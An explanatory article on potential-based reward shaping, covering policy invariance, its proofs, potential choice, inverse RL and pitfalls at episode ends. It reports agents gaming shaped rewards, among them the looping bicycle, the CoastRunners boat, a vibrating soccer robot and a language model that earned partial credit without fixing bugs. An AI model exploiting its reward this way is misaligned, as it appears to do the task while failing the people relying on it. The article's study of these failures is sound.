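# Potential-based reward shaping in deep reinforcement learning: why it preserves optimal policies, and how heuristic shaping can bake in designer bias

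## What is reward shaping, and what went wrong with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra reward for steps that look like progress, hoping that the agent will learn faster than it would from the task's own reward. This often works, but in some well-known cases the agent learned to collect the extra reward and never did the task. Researchers developed a theory of safe shaping because of these failures.

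The name comes from animal training. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of teaching an animal to press a lever for food. Feeding the animal whenever it comes near the lever builds the behaviour sooner than waiting for it to hit the lever by accident. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a university lecture, describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers the same way. The dog gets a treat first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer keeps changing the rules as the dog improves, which Parr doubts is practical with an algorithm. In reinforcement learning, the extra reward is usually a fixed formula that stays in force even after the agent has found a way to exploit it.

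### The basic vocabulary

The standard model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a task reward R(s, a, s') for moving from state s to state s' by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The discounted return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

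Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a corridor of five cells that is small enough to work through by hand. The two end cells finish the episode. In the three middle cells, s₁, s₂ and s₃ from top to bottom, the agent can move up or down. Entering the bottom cell earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the optimal policy is to always move down. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

- The value function V(s) is the expected return from a state. Under the optimal policy V(s₃) = 1, V(s₂) = 0.9 and V(s₁) = 0.81.
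- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after a given first action. Going up from s₂ wastes a move and leaves the agent in s₁, so Q(s₂, up) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than what the policy would get on average. Here A(s₂, up) = 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171.

The agent starts without knowing these numbers and has to estimate them. Many algorithms do so with the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s') − V(s), which is the gap between the current estimate for a state and one made a step later with slightly more information. After each move, the algorithm shifts V(s) by some fraction of δ. Suppose all the estimates begin at zero and the fraction is one half. Every move has δ = 0 until the agent first steps from s₃ into the bottom cell. Then δ = 1, and V(s₃) becomes 0.5. The next time the agent moves from s₂ to s₃, δ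 = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and V(s₂) rises too, so the value estimates spread back from the goal one cell at a time.

For three cells, the algorithm can store its estimates in a table. A robot with a camera will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice, so a table is useless. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and then what the agent learns in one state also changes its estimates for similar states. In continuous control, the actions are real numbers, such as the torque at each joint of a leg, so the agent also can't find the best action by comparing Q across a short list. A common solution is to train two networks, a policy that outputs actions directly and a critic that estimates values. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to decide which actions the policy should take more often.

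### Sparse rewards and the added term

In the corridor, a random agent soon reaches the goal, but in harder tasks it may not. If success takes one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it does, every temporal-difference error is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Even after a first success, the agent has to work out which of its many earlier decisions deserved the credit. Laud calls this the temporal credit assignment problem.

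In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define reward density as the share of a task's possible transitions that earn more than the base reward. They call the reward sparse if that share is above zero but very small. They then show that density is a poor guide to difficulty, using an example built to make the point. In a small map with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, they disabled up to four unrewarded transitions. This raised the density slightly, from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, yet an agent moving at random reached the goal less often. Difficulty therefore depends on where the rewards are as well as how many there are.

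Molinghen and Lenaerts's second experiment, which bears more directly on shaping, used a grid world where several agents had to get past laser beams. Each beam was safe only for the agent of the same colour, which could block it for the others. Crossing a laser was necessary but earned no reward. When Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each agent's first crossing, in a form that preserves the optimal policy, the agents learned a good policy much faster. Delaying that reward by one to four steps made the learned policies worse, although the number of rewards stayed the same. The experiment covers one algorithm in one small environment, but its results fit the usual argument for shaping, that feedback soon after a useful step helps more than feedback at the end.

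The designer adds a shaping reward F(s, a, s') to the task reward R and trains the agent on the sum R' = R + F. R alone still determines how good the final policy is. A typical case comes from visual navigation, where an agent has to find the place shown in a photograph. *OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) breaks the usual reward for this task into a fixed reward for stopping close to the goal, a small penalty per time step, and a shaping term equal to how much closer the agent has just moved to the goal. The first two terms define success as reaching the goal quickly, and the third is there only to help the agent learn.

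Adding F to R is different from replacing R, though people often group the failures of both together. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it only with the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The score had replaced the task reward, so R was absent from the training signal. Additive shaping keeps R in the signal, so one can ask whether the agent that does best on R + F also does best on R.

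### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the best-known failure of reward shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They used Sarsa, an algorithm that learns action values from temporal-difference errors, to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, progress towards the goal earned a bonus, while riding in the wrong direction carried no penalty. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

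That is a sensible way to earn this reward. On half of each lap the bicycle is getting closer to the goal and collects the bonus; on the other half it is getting further away, and that costs nothing. With a distant goal, a lap of 20 to 50 metres' radius contains roughly 40 to 100 metres of rewarded approach, and the bicycle ends up where it began, ready to do it again. (Some later accounts garble the story. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) has the bicycle circling near the goal, and Parr has the bonus going to balance. Randløv and Alstrøm's own description has neither.)

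Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Rewards are undiscounted, with −1 for each step between neighbouring positions and 100 for the last step, into the goal. To encourage the agent to reach the goal quickly, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every rightward step between positions. The table gives the totals, along with those for a variant that also subtracts 3 from the reward for each leftward step.

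| Reward | Step right | Step left | One step right and back | Straight run from the far end to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 for stepping right | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Bonus of 3 right, penalty of 3 left | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the task reward alone, the agent loses 2 each time it goes back and forth, so it should head for the goal. The bonus turns that loss into a gain of 1. After 107 loops, the agent has collected more than the 106 it would get from riding straight to the goal. Adding one more loop to any plan that eventually reaches the goal earns 1 more, so no such plan can be the best one. The looping isn't a failure to learn, because the better the agent learns, the more surely it will loop.

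Discounting limits how much the agent can earn by looping forever. When it is next to the goal, the agent can take the 100 at once or step back and forth forever, which is worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 49, so the agent goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 499, so the agent loops. The switch happens near γ = 0.995. Whether the same bonus keeps the agent from the goal can therefore depend on a discount factor that the designer may well have chosen for other reasons.

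A smaller bonus can fix this, but only because each step here carries a penalty. If b is the bonus for a rightward step, a loop in the undiscounted version earns b − 2, so any bonus below 2 is safe. In a sparse-reward task, where ordinary steps give no reward or penalty, the loop earns b, and without discounting even a tiny bonus is enough to keep the agent from the goal. Parr says that balancing the size of the two rewards is possible in principle but tricky in practice, which seems right because the designer would need to know in advance how much the agent can earn from every loop in the task. In the repair shown in the last row of the table, the agent loses on the way left whatever it gained on the way right. A loop then earns the same total reward as in the original task, regardless of the bonus's size.

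### The same loop elsewhere

The other standard example is a soccer-playing robot that gets a reward for touching the ball. It stands next to the ball and vibrates to touch it repeatedly, without trying to score. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits the story to Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). In Murphy's version, the agent alternates between being in contact with the ball and out of contact. It gets a reward for making contact and no penalty for breaking it, so it can keep collecting reward by repeating this two-state cycle, just as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

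The problem persists with larger networks. Yadav and colleagues began with a reward from earlier work that included a bonus for turning to face the goal, available only within a certain radius of it. Their agent learned to enter the radius, turn towards the goal, leave, turn back and start over, without ending the episode. They suspect that earlier users of this reward missed the loop because it appears only when training is large enough. If they are right, a short training run is weak evidence that a shaping reward is safe, since the agent may not have found the loop yet. They fixed the reward using the approach in the last row of the table, so that an agent that leaves the radius loses what it gained by turning.

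Shaping can also go wrong without any loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on training a language model with 14 billion parameters to fix software bugs. The true reward was all or nothing, and in whole groups of attempts every attempt scored zero. The training method learns from differences within a group, so these groups provided no learning signal. The trainers added partial credit for editing a file, running the tests and producing a change to the code. This restored a signal and kept the run going, but the model could earn the credit without fixing anything, and it got no better at repairing bugs. *What Broke & Why* attributes the failure to the choice of signal, not to shaping itself, and adds that this model couldn't have earned the real reward anyway. A better signal might therefore not have helped.

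### Which shaping rewards are safe?

One response to these problems is to avoid shaping. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent robotics projects train on sparse success rewards alone, though others keep looking for denser ones. A second response is to shape rewards anyway and tune them by hand until the behaviour looks right. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes ordinary shaping, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, as the predominant practice in robotics.

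Ng and colleagues instead looked for a general rule for which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy unchanged. They traced several of the known bugs to shaping rewards that are not differences of a potential, a number assigned to each state. Parr explains that if the shaping rewards around every closed loop add up to zero, going in circles earns nothing extra. This condition would prevent the bicycle and soccer robot failures, at least without discounting. It is less obvious whether it is enough to preserve the optimal policy in every task, or what the rule should be when later rewards count for less.

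## Why does a difference of potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Ng, Harada and Russell found that a shaping reward is safe in every task if it is a difference of potentials, with the discount factor in the right place. Φ(s) stands for the potential of state s, usually the designer's guess at how promising the state is. For moving from s to s', the agent receives

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

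on top of the task reward. The theorem has two halves. The first is policy invariance: whatever potential the designer picks, the task with shaping has the same optimal policies as the task without it. The second is a converse. If no potential produces F in this way, then some task exists in which adding F changes the best policy.

*Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus (1975) with an earlier result similar to the first half, under the name "transformation method".

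### Adding up the shaping reward

The shortest proof of the first half adds up the shaping reward along a single run. Suppose the agent starts in s₀ and moves through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. With the usual discounting, its shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this telescoping. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to nothing as the run goes on, and the shaping reward over the whole run comes to −Φ(s₀). (In tasks that end, setting the potential of every final state to zero has the same effect.)

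The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the return of every run that starts at s₀, whatever the agent does and whatever random transitions occur. Every policy's expected return from s₀ is therefore reduced by the same number, so the policy with the highest expected return stays the same.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops an analogy with physics that explains the word "potential". The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends only on where the path starts and ends. The same is true of the total shaping reward along a path, except that with discounting it also depends on the number of steps.

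The repaired bicycle reward from the earlier table follows this rule with γ = 1. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9, so the last step earns nothing extra. Every route from the far end to the goal therefore gains 9 − 0 = 9, regardless of detours, which is why the straight run's total in the table rose from 97 to 106.

With discounting, an agent that follows a loop of n steps from s back to s earns γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) in shaping reward, which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. If Φ(s) is negative, the agent gains reward from the loop. For example, with γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = −20, a two-step loop earns 0.81 × (−20) + 20 = 3.8. This seems to reward the agent for going in circles, as in the bicycle example.

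Going round the loop doesn't increase the agent's total shaping reward, because from state s the agent will collect 20 whatever it does. The loop gives it 3.8 of that and returns it to s two steps later, with the same 20 still to come. Discounted to the start of the loop, that 20 is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, and 3.8 + 16.2 = 20. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common statement that loops give no shaping reward. The correct, weaker claim is that no policy can raise its total by looping.

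This also explains why γ has to be in the formula. Suppose a designer reuses the bicycle's +3 and −3 in a task with γ = 0.9. The penalty for the step back comes one step later than the bonus, so it counts for only 2.7, and each loop leaves the agent 0.3 ahead. Using γΦ(s') in place of Φ(s') removes this gain.

### Subtracting the potential from the Bellman equation

A second proof shows what happens to the value of each action. It starts from the Bellman equation, which says that the optimal value of an action is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the best action after that:

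Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q(s', a') ]

Here E is the average over possible next states s', and the maximum is over the actions a' available there. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s') and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

The two terms after R are the shaping reward F. If Q'(s, a) stands for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

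Q'(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max Q'(s', a') ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1 and, say, a finite set of states, it has only one solution, so Q' must be the optimal action values of the shaped task. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the best action there stays the same.

The same argument holds for any policy π, optimal or not. Replacing the maximum with an average over the actions π would take gives Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) for that policy. Since every policy's value at s changes by the same amount, shaping preserves both the ranking of policies and the differences between their values. A policy that falls 1 short of the best possible return in the shaped task also falls 1 short in the real one. *Reward Shaping* adds that advantages are unchanged, since Φ(s) cancels.

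This version of the result is arguably more useful for deep reinforcement learning, because a neural network trained on a hard task will rarely reach the exact optimum. If the theorem covered only optimal policies, a policy that was almost optimal with shaping could still be terrible without it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse, that a change to the reward is potential shaping if it shifts the return of every run from a given state by the same constant.

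### A potential that is badly wrong

The potential doesn't have to be a good guess. Take a task with γ = 0.9 and two states, A and B. From A, the agent can exit for a reward of 5, or it can move to B for 0 and then exit from there for 10. Moving to B is optimal because it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for exiting at once.

Now suppose the designer believes that B is a disaster and sets Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = −20, with 0 for both exits.

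| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to exit | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−20) − 2 = −20 | −20 |
| B to exit | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 30 |

Exiting at once is now worth 3. Going through B is worth −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7. Both values have dropped by Φ(A) = 2, so B is still ahead, and still by 4. The agent pays heavily to enter B and gets the money back when it leaves. (A learner that has never got past B has seen the −20 and not the 30, which is a problem for learning but not for the optimal policy.)

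If a designer with the same belief instead subtracts 20 from the reward for entering B and never adds it back, going through B is worth −20 + 9 = −11 and exiting is worth 5, so the optimal policy changes.

This robustness is useful when the potential comes from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to build potentials for sparse-reward tasks. The model's estimates of how close a scene is to the goal can easily be wrong. The method relies on the theorem that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies even when the potential is incorrect.

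### Why no other form is safe everywhere

To prove the converse, we must construct, for any F that isn't a potential difference, a task in which adding F reverses the best choice. In the version below, we assume γ < 1 and choose both the transitions and the task reward.

1. Suppose F treats two actions differently even though both lead from s to s'. Build a task where both actions always lead from s to s', and give the action with less shaping reward a task reward of half the difference. That action is better in the real task and worse with shaping. So a safe F can depend only on s and s', and F(s, s') is enough notation from here on.

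2. Pick any state Z as a resting place and subtract the number F(Z, Z) from F everywhere. Subtracting a constant is itself potential shaping, with the same potential F(Z, Z)/(1 − γ) in every state. By the first half of the theorem, it has no effect on which policies are optimal. It also can't turn a potential difference into something else, or the reverse. After this step F(Z, Z) = 0, so an agent resting in Z earns no more shaping reward.

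3. Work out what the potential would have to be if there were one. F(Z, Z) = 0 forces Φ(Z) = 0. Then F(s, Z) = γ × 0 − Φ(s), so the only candidate is Φ(s) = −F(s, Z).

4. By assumption F isn't a potential difference, so this candidate must fail for some pair of states X and Y. That means F(X, Y) differs from γΦ(Y) − Φ(X), which equals F(X, Z) − γF(Y, Z). Rearranged, the number D = F(X, Y) + γF(Y, Z) − F(X, Z) is not zero.

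5. D compares two routes. The first two terms are the shaping reward for going from X to Z by way of Y, and the last is the shaping reward for going straight from X to Z. Build a task in which the agent chooses between these routes at X and then rests in Z forever. If D is positive, shaping favours the detour, so put a task reward of D/2 on the direct step and 0 on everything else. The direct route is better by D/2 in the real task, and the detour is better by D/2 with shaping. If D is negative, put the reward of |D|/2 on the step from X to Y, and the reversal goes the other way.

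(If X and Y are the same state, or X is Z itself, the agent can repeat the step that the proof compares. The same reward still reverses the choice.)

The penalty for entering B, with no later bonus to offset it, fits this pattern, with A as X, B as Y and the exit as Z. F is −20 on the step from A to B and 0 elsewhere, so D = −20. If the task's only reward is 10 for entering B, the agent should go to B, but it won't once the penalty is added.

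The converse establishes only that every other form of shaping fails in some task, chosen by the prover, which may not be the designer's task. In the two-exit task, for example, a penalty of 3 for entering B that is never offset later is not a potential difference, but B is still worth 6 against 5 for the exit. Any penalty below 4 would also leave the optimal policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that other changes may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes misread the result as meaning that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

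The 1999 proof relies on being able to construct any transitions, including a direct jump from X to Z. On a grid where the agent moves one cell at a time, many of those jumps are impossible, so the proof doesn't settle whether a designer who knows the task is a grid could safely use another form of shaping. Jenner and colleagues resolved most of this question. They compare two endless routes from the same state instead of using the short detour, and they need only a much weaker assumption, that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might have separate actions for reaching them. Under that assumption, bounded potential differences are still the only additive rewards that are always safe. This holds for a designer who knows that the task is a grid but not where the walls are or how noisy the moves are.

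When the transitions and the task reward are fixed and known exactly, more reward changes may preserve the optimal policy, according to the course notes *Inverse RL*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the precise condition. A new reward keeps the old optimal actions if, for some function Ψ over states, the expected value of new reward + γΨ(s') equals Ψ(s) for every optimal action and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ is then the value function for the new reward. For the charge of 3, Ψ(A) = 6 and Ψ(B) = 10 meet the condition at A, because stepping to B gives −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 and exiting gives only 5.

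Checking this condition, however, requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knows that has little need for shaping. The designer also has less freedom if the ranking of all policies matters, not only which one is best. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies alike in a known environment only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other: potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The last two add no guidance about which states are promising, so potentials are more or less the only option for that purpose.

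### What makes a good potential?

Every potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but some are more helpful than others. Klassen describes experiments in the 1999 paper that suggest what to aim for when choosing one.

The first experiment used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move in any of four directions. It succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise moved in a random direction. Each step cost 1, and there was no discounting. The potential was

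Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8,

where the distance counts horizontal plus vertical moves. An agent heading for the goal gains about 0.8 cells per step, because the random moves roughly cancel out, so Φ₀ is an estimate of minus the number of steps remaining. In this task that is what the optimal value function measures. Ng and colleagues compared learning with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀ and with no shaping.

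Either potential should help, because without shaping every step earns −1 and an untrained agent can't tell good moves from bad ones. With Φ₀, each cell of progress is worth 1/0.8 = 1.25. Trying to move towards the goal then earns −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on average, and trying to move away earns −2. The agent can detect this difference after a few steps, without having found the goal. With half of Φ₀, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, a smaller difference that still favours moving towards the goal.

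In the second experiment the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags it already had. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, since the next flag may lie in the opposite direction, so the potential counted progress through the list:

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. There are five stages, four flags and the goal. The fraction goes from 0.9 with no flags to 0.1 with all four, so for a given t each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. The extra 0.5 presumably places the agent halfway through its current stage. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

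They report "substantial reductions in learning time" from both distance-based and subgoal-based potentials. The tasks were small, and in both cases the designers had a fair idea of the solution when they wrote the potential. The experiments are good evidence that an accurate guess speeds up learning, but they don't test inaccurate guesses or tasks as complex as controlling a robot from camera images.

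Both potentials are attempts to approximate V*, the value function of the optimal policy. If the designer could set Φ = V* exactly, the shaped task would be almost trivial. Its optimal value function would be V* − V* = 0 in every state. In the two-exit task V*(A) = 9 and V*(B) = 10, which gives these shaped rewards:

- Exit from A: 5 − 9 = −4.
- A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0.
- B to exit: 10 − 10 = 0.

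The right choice at A is now the one with the higher immediate reward, so an agent that never looks beyond its next step would find it. This holds in general because the potential already accounts for future rewards. The expected shaped reward for an action is E[R + γV*(s')] − V*(s), which is the action's advantage under the optimal policy. It is zero for the best action and negative for all the others. Parr makes the same point about value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states until the values settle. If it starts from zero and Φ = V*, it finishes after one sweep because the optimal values under the shaped reward are all zero.

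Choosing Φ = V* is circular, because anyone who knows V* and how the actions work can already derive the optimal policy. In practice, designers look for a function that is easy to compute and rises and falls with V*. Parr's example is balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the task reward only penalises a crash. Using minus the pole's angle from upright as the potential gives the agent early evidence that tipping over is bad. This potential is very different from the true value function, which also depends on things like how fast the pole is falling, but it usually guides the agent correctly when the pole is near upright.

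### What behaviour can and can't reveal about a reward

Policy invariance creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes an expert's behaviour and tries to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. If a reward R explains the behaviour, then R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) explains it just as well, for any Φ. Observing the expert for longer doesn't help, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour.

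Suppose an observer sees an agent in the two-exit task go to B and then leave. The rewards could be 5, 0 and 10, as in the original task, or 3, −20 and 30, as in the version with the bad potential. The second set makes entering B look like a sacrifice, but the observer can't rule it out from anything the agent does.

An imperfect expert's mistakes can reveal how much better one action is than another, but Skalse and colleagues show that they don't fully determine the rewards. Their expert is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β sets how reliably it picks the best one. With β = 1, it picks B over the immediate exit with odds of e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. An observer can work out the gap of 4 from those odds, but not from watching a perfect expert, which always picks B. Shaping leaves advantages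 unchanged, however, so the odds are the same under both sets of rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited data on this behaviour would leave exactly two things undetermined: potential shaping, and the movement of reward between the possible outcomes of an action.

Asking people to compare behaviours can reveal more about the reward, depending on what they compare. If they see only complete runs from the start, the potentials cancel as before, and the two routes from A differ by 4 under either set of rewards. If they also compare short fragments, the potentials no longer cancel, because the fragments stop in different states. The single step from A to the exit earns 5 more than the step from A to B under the original rewards and 23 more under the shaped ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between fragments completely determine the reward for all possible transitions.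 Their result assumes unlimited data and a particular formula for human error, in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, so it is better read as an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal than as a description of real data.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. An unknown potential is a serious problem for someone who wants to read the reward to learn what the expert cares about, as the "sacrifice" at B shows. It also distorts number-by-number comparisons of two inferred rewards. Jenner and colleagues suggest first replacing each reward with a standard representative. Among all the rewards that differ from it only by a potential, they choose the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared values, which is unique. Two rewards that differ only by shaping then become identical.

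An unknown potential does no harm if the goal is to train a new agent, even in a different environment, because policy invariance holds for any transitions. The other ambiguity is much worse when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 10 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 100 and −90, so the expert behaves identically under both pairs. In a new environment where the action always leads to the first outcome, its reward is 0 under the first pair and 100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a very broad class of data, the inferred reward for an action can take any value wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones.

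## Under what conditions does the guarantee hold?

The proofs of policy invariance assume that the potential depends only on the state and stays fixed throughout training, that the shaping formula uses the same γ as the learner, and that a run either goes on forever or ends in a state whose potential is zero. These assumptions are easy to break in practice, and breaking any one of them can change the optimal policy. Much of the theory since 1999 is about which assumptions a designer can relax and what must replace them.

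### The end of an episode

Most training is episodic, meaning each run ends at a goal, a crash or a time limit. After N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero in an endless task but remains when an episode ends, and the agent can influence it because its actions determine where and when that happens. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this leftover term can change which policy is optimal.

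In the two-exit task with the bad potential, exiting at once was worth 3 and going through B was worth 7 when both exits had a potential of zero. If the first exit has a potential of 6 instead, exiting at once is worth 5 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 8.4, which is more than 7, so the agent takes the reward of 5 and never collects the 10. In Grześ's more extreme example, one terminal state gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent chooses the state with no reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

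The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward, not the potential, to zero on the last step, and the 2017 paper explains why that fails. In the two-exit task, the agent would still lose 20 on entering B but would no longer recover it on leaving. Going through B would be worth −20 + 0.9 × 10 = −11, compared with 5 for exiting at once.

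Without discounting, terminal states can have any constant potential, not just zero, as long as they all share it. This is why the goal in the repaired bicycle example could have a potential of 9. With discounting, even a shared constant C can change the optimal policy, because γᴺC depends on how long the episode lasts. In the two-exit task, exiting at once gains 0.9C and going through B gains 0.81C, so the agent leaves early if C is above about 44. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* gives a more general sufficient condition: at every step t, the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the action taken at that step.

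Time limits are easy to overlook. Many training programs stop a run after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. If the learner treats this as the end of the task, with no reward to come, Grześ's rule also applies, so the potential of the last state must be zero for that run. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

For example, suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the cell next to the goal has a potential of 10, γ is 0.99, and each run stops after 100 steps. The designer sets the potential to zero at the goal but forgets to do the same when a run times out. An agent that waits beside the goal until time runs out keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 3.7, from the shaping, which is more than it could get by reaching the goal.

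Other learners treat the time limit as an interruption and use the critic's estimate of the last state's value in place of the rewards that would have followed. The last state should then keep its usual potential, because the task hasn't ended. The critic estimates V − Φ, so the γΦ(s') in the last shaping reward cancels the −γΦ(s') in the discounted estimate. Setting the potential to zero would introduce an error of γΦ(s'). A designer therefore has to know which convention the training code follows.

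R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it, can use the leftover term to guide exploration. It assigns the highest possible value to any state it hasn't sampled enough, which leads the agent to explore those states. Its plans stop at these unknown states, so they behave like terminal states. If their potentials were all zero, shaping would have no effect on exploration, however informative the potential was elsewhere. Grześ proves that R-max stays optimistic as long as unknown states have potentials of zero or more and real terminal states have zero. The designer can then give higher potentials to the unknown states that look most promising. Earlier work required the potential to be at least as high as the true optimal value everywhere, which Grześ traces to an algebraic mistake.

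Terminal potentials also matter when several agents learn together. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria (sets of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own), even if each agent has a different potential. They also prove that no other form of shaping does so in every game. They set terminal potentials to zero, and Grześ shows with a two-step coordination game that a large potential on one final state can create a new equilibrium at the worst outcome.

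### The discount factor

A designer who rewards plain progress, Φ(s') − Φ(s), has left out the discount factor. The error is easy to isolate:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is an extra reward on every step for arriving in a state with a high potential, or a penalty if the potential is negative. No other potential could produce the same total, because staying in a state earns nothing under the plain formula. A potential Ψ would give γΨ(s) − Ψ(s) for staying, which is zero only if Ψ(s) = 0. If that holds in every state, there is no shaping.

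Leaving out γ put the bicycle 0.3 ahead on each loop when γ was 0.9. Over an endless run, the extra terms from this error add up to a weighted average of the potentials of the states the agent enters, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ sum to 1. The error therefore can't reverse the choice between two policies whose returns differ by more than the gap between the highest and lowest potentials. In the two-exit task, going through B is ahead by 4 + 0.1 × Φ(B). With Φ(B) = −20, the lead falls from 4 to 2. If Φ(B) is below −40, the agent takes the wrong exit.

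The visual navigation reward described earlier, equal to how much closer the agent has just moved to the goal, has this plain form, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential. For a learner that discounts future rewards, the extra term is a small penalty on every step, proportional to the remaining distance. The penalty mostly pushes the agent in the right direction, but it can make a route that gets close quickly and then lingers look better than a shorter route that begins with a detour.

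The same problem arises when the shaping formula and the learner use different values of γ. If the shaping code uses 0.99 and the learner uses 0.95, an extra 0.04Φ(s') remains on every step. Anyone who tunes the learner's discount factor has to make the same change in the shaping code.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, or have a program learn it from data. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with the formula for this case:

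F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s).

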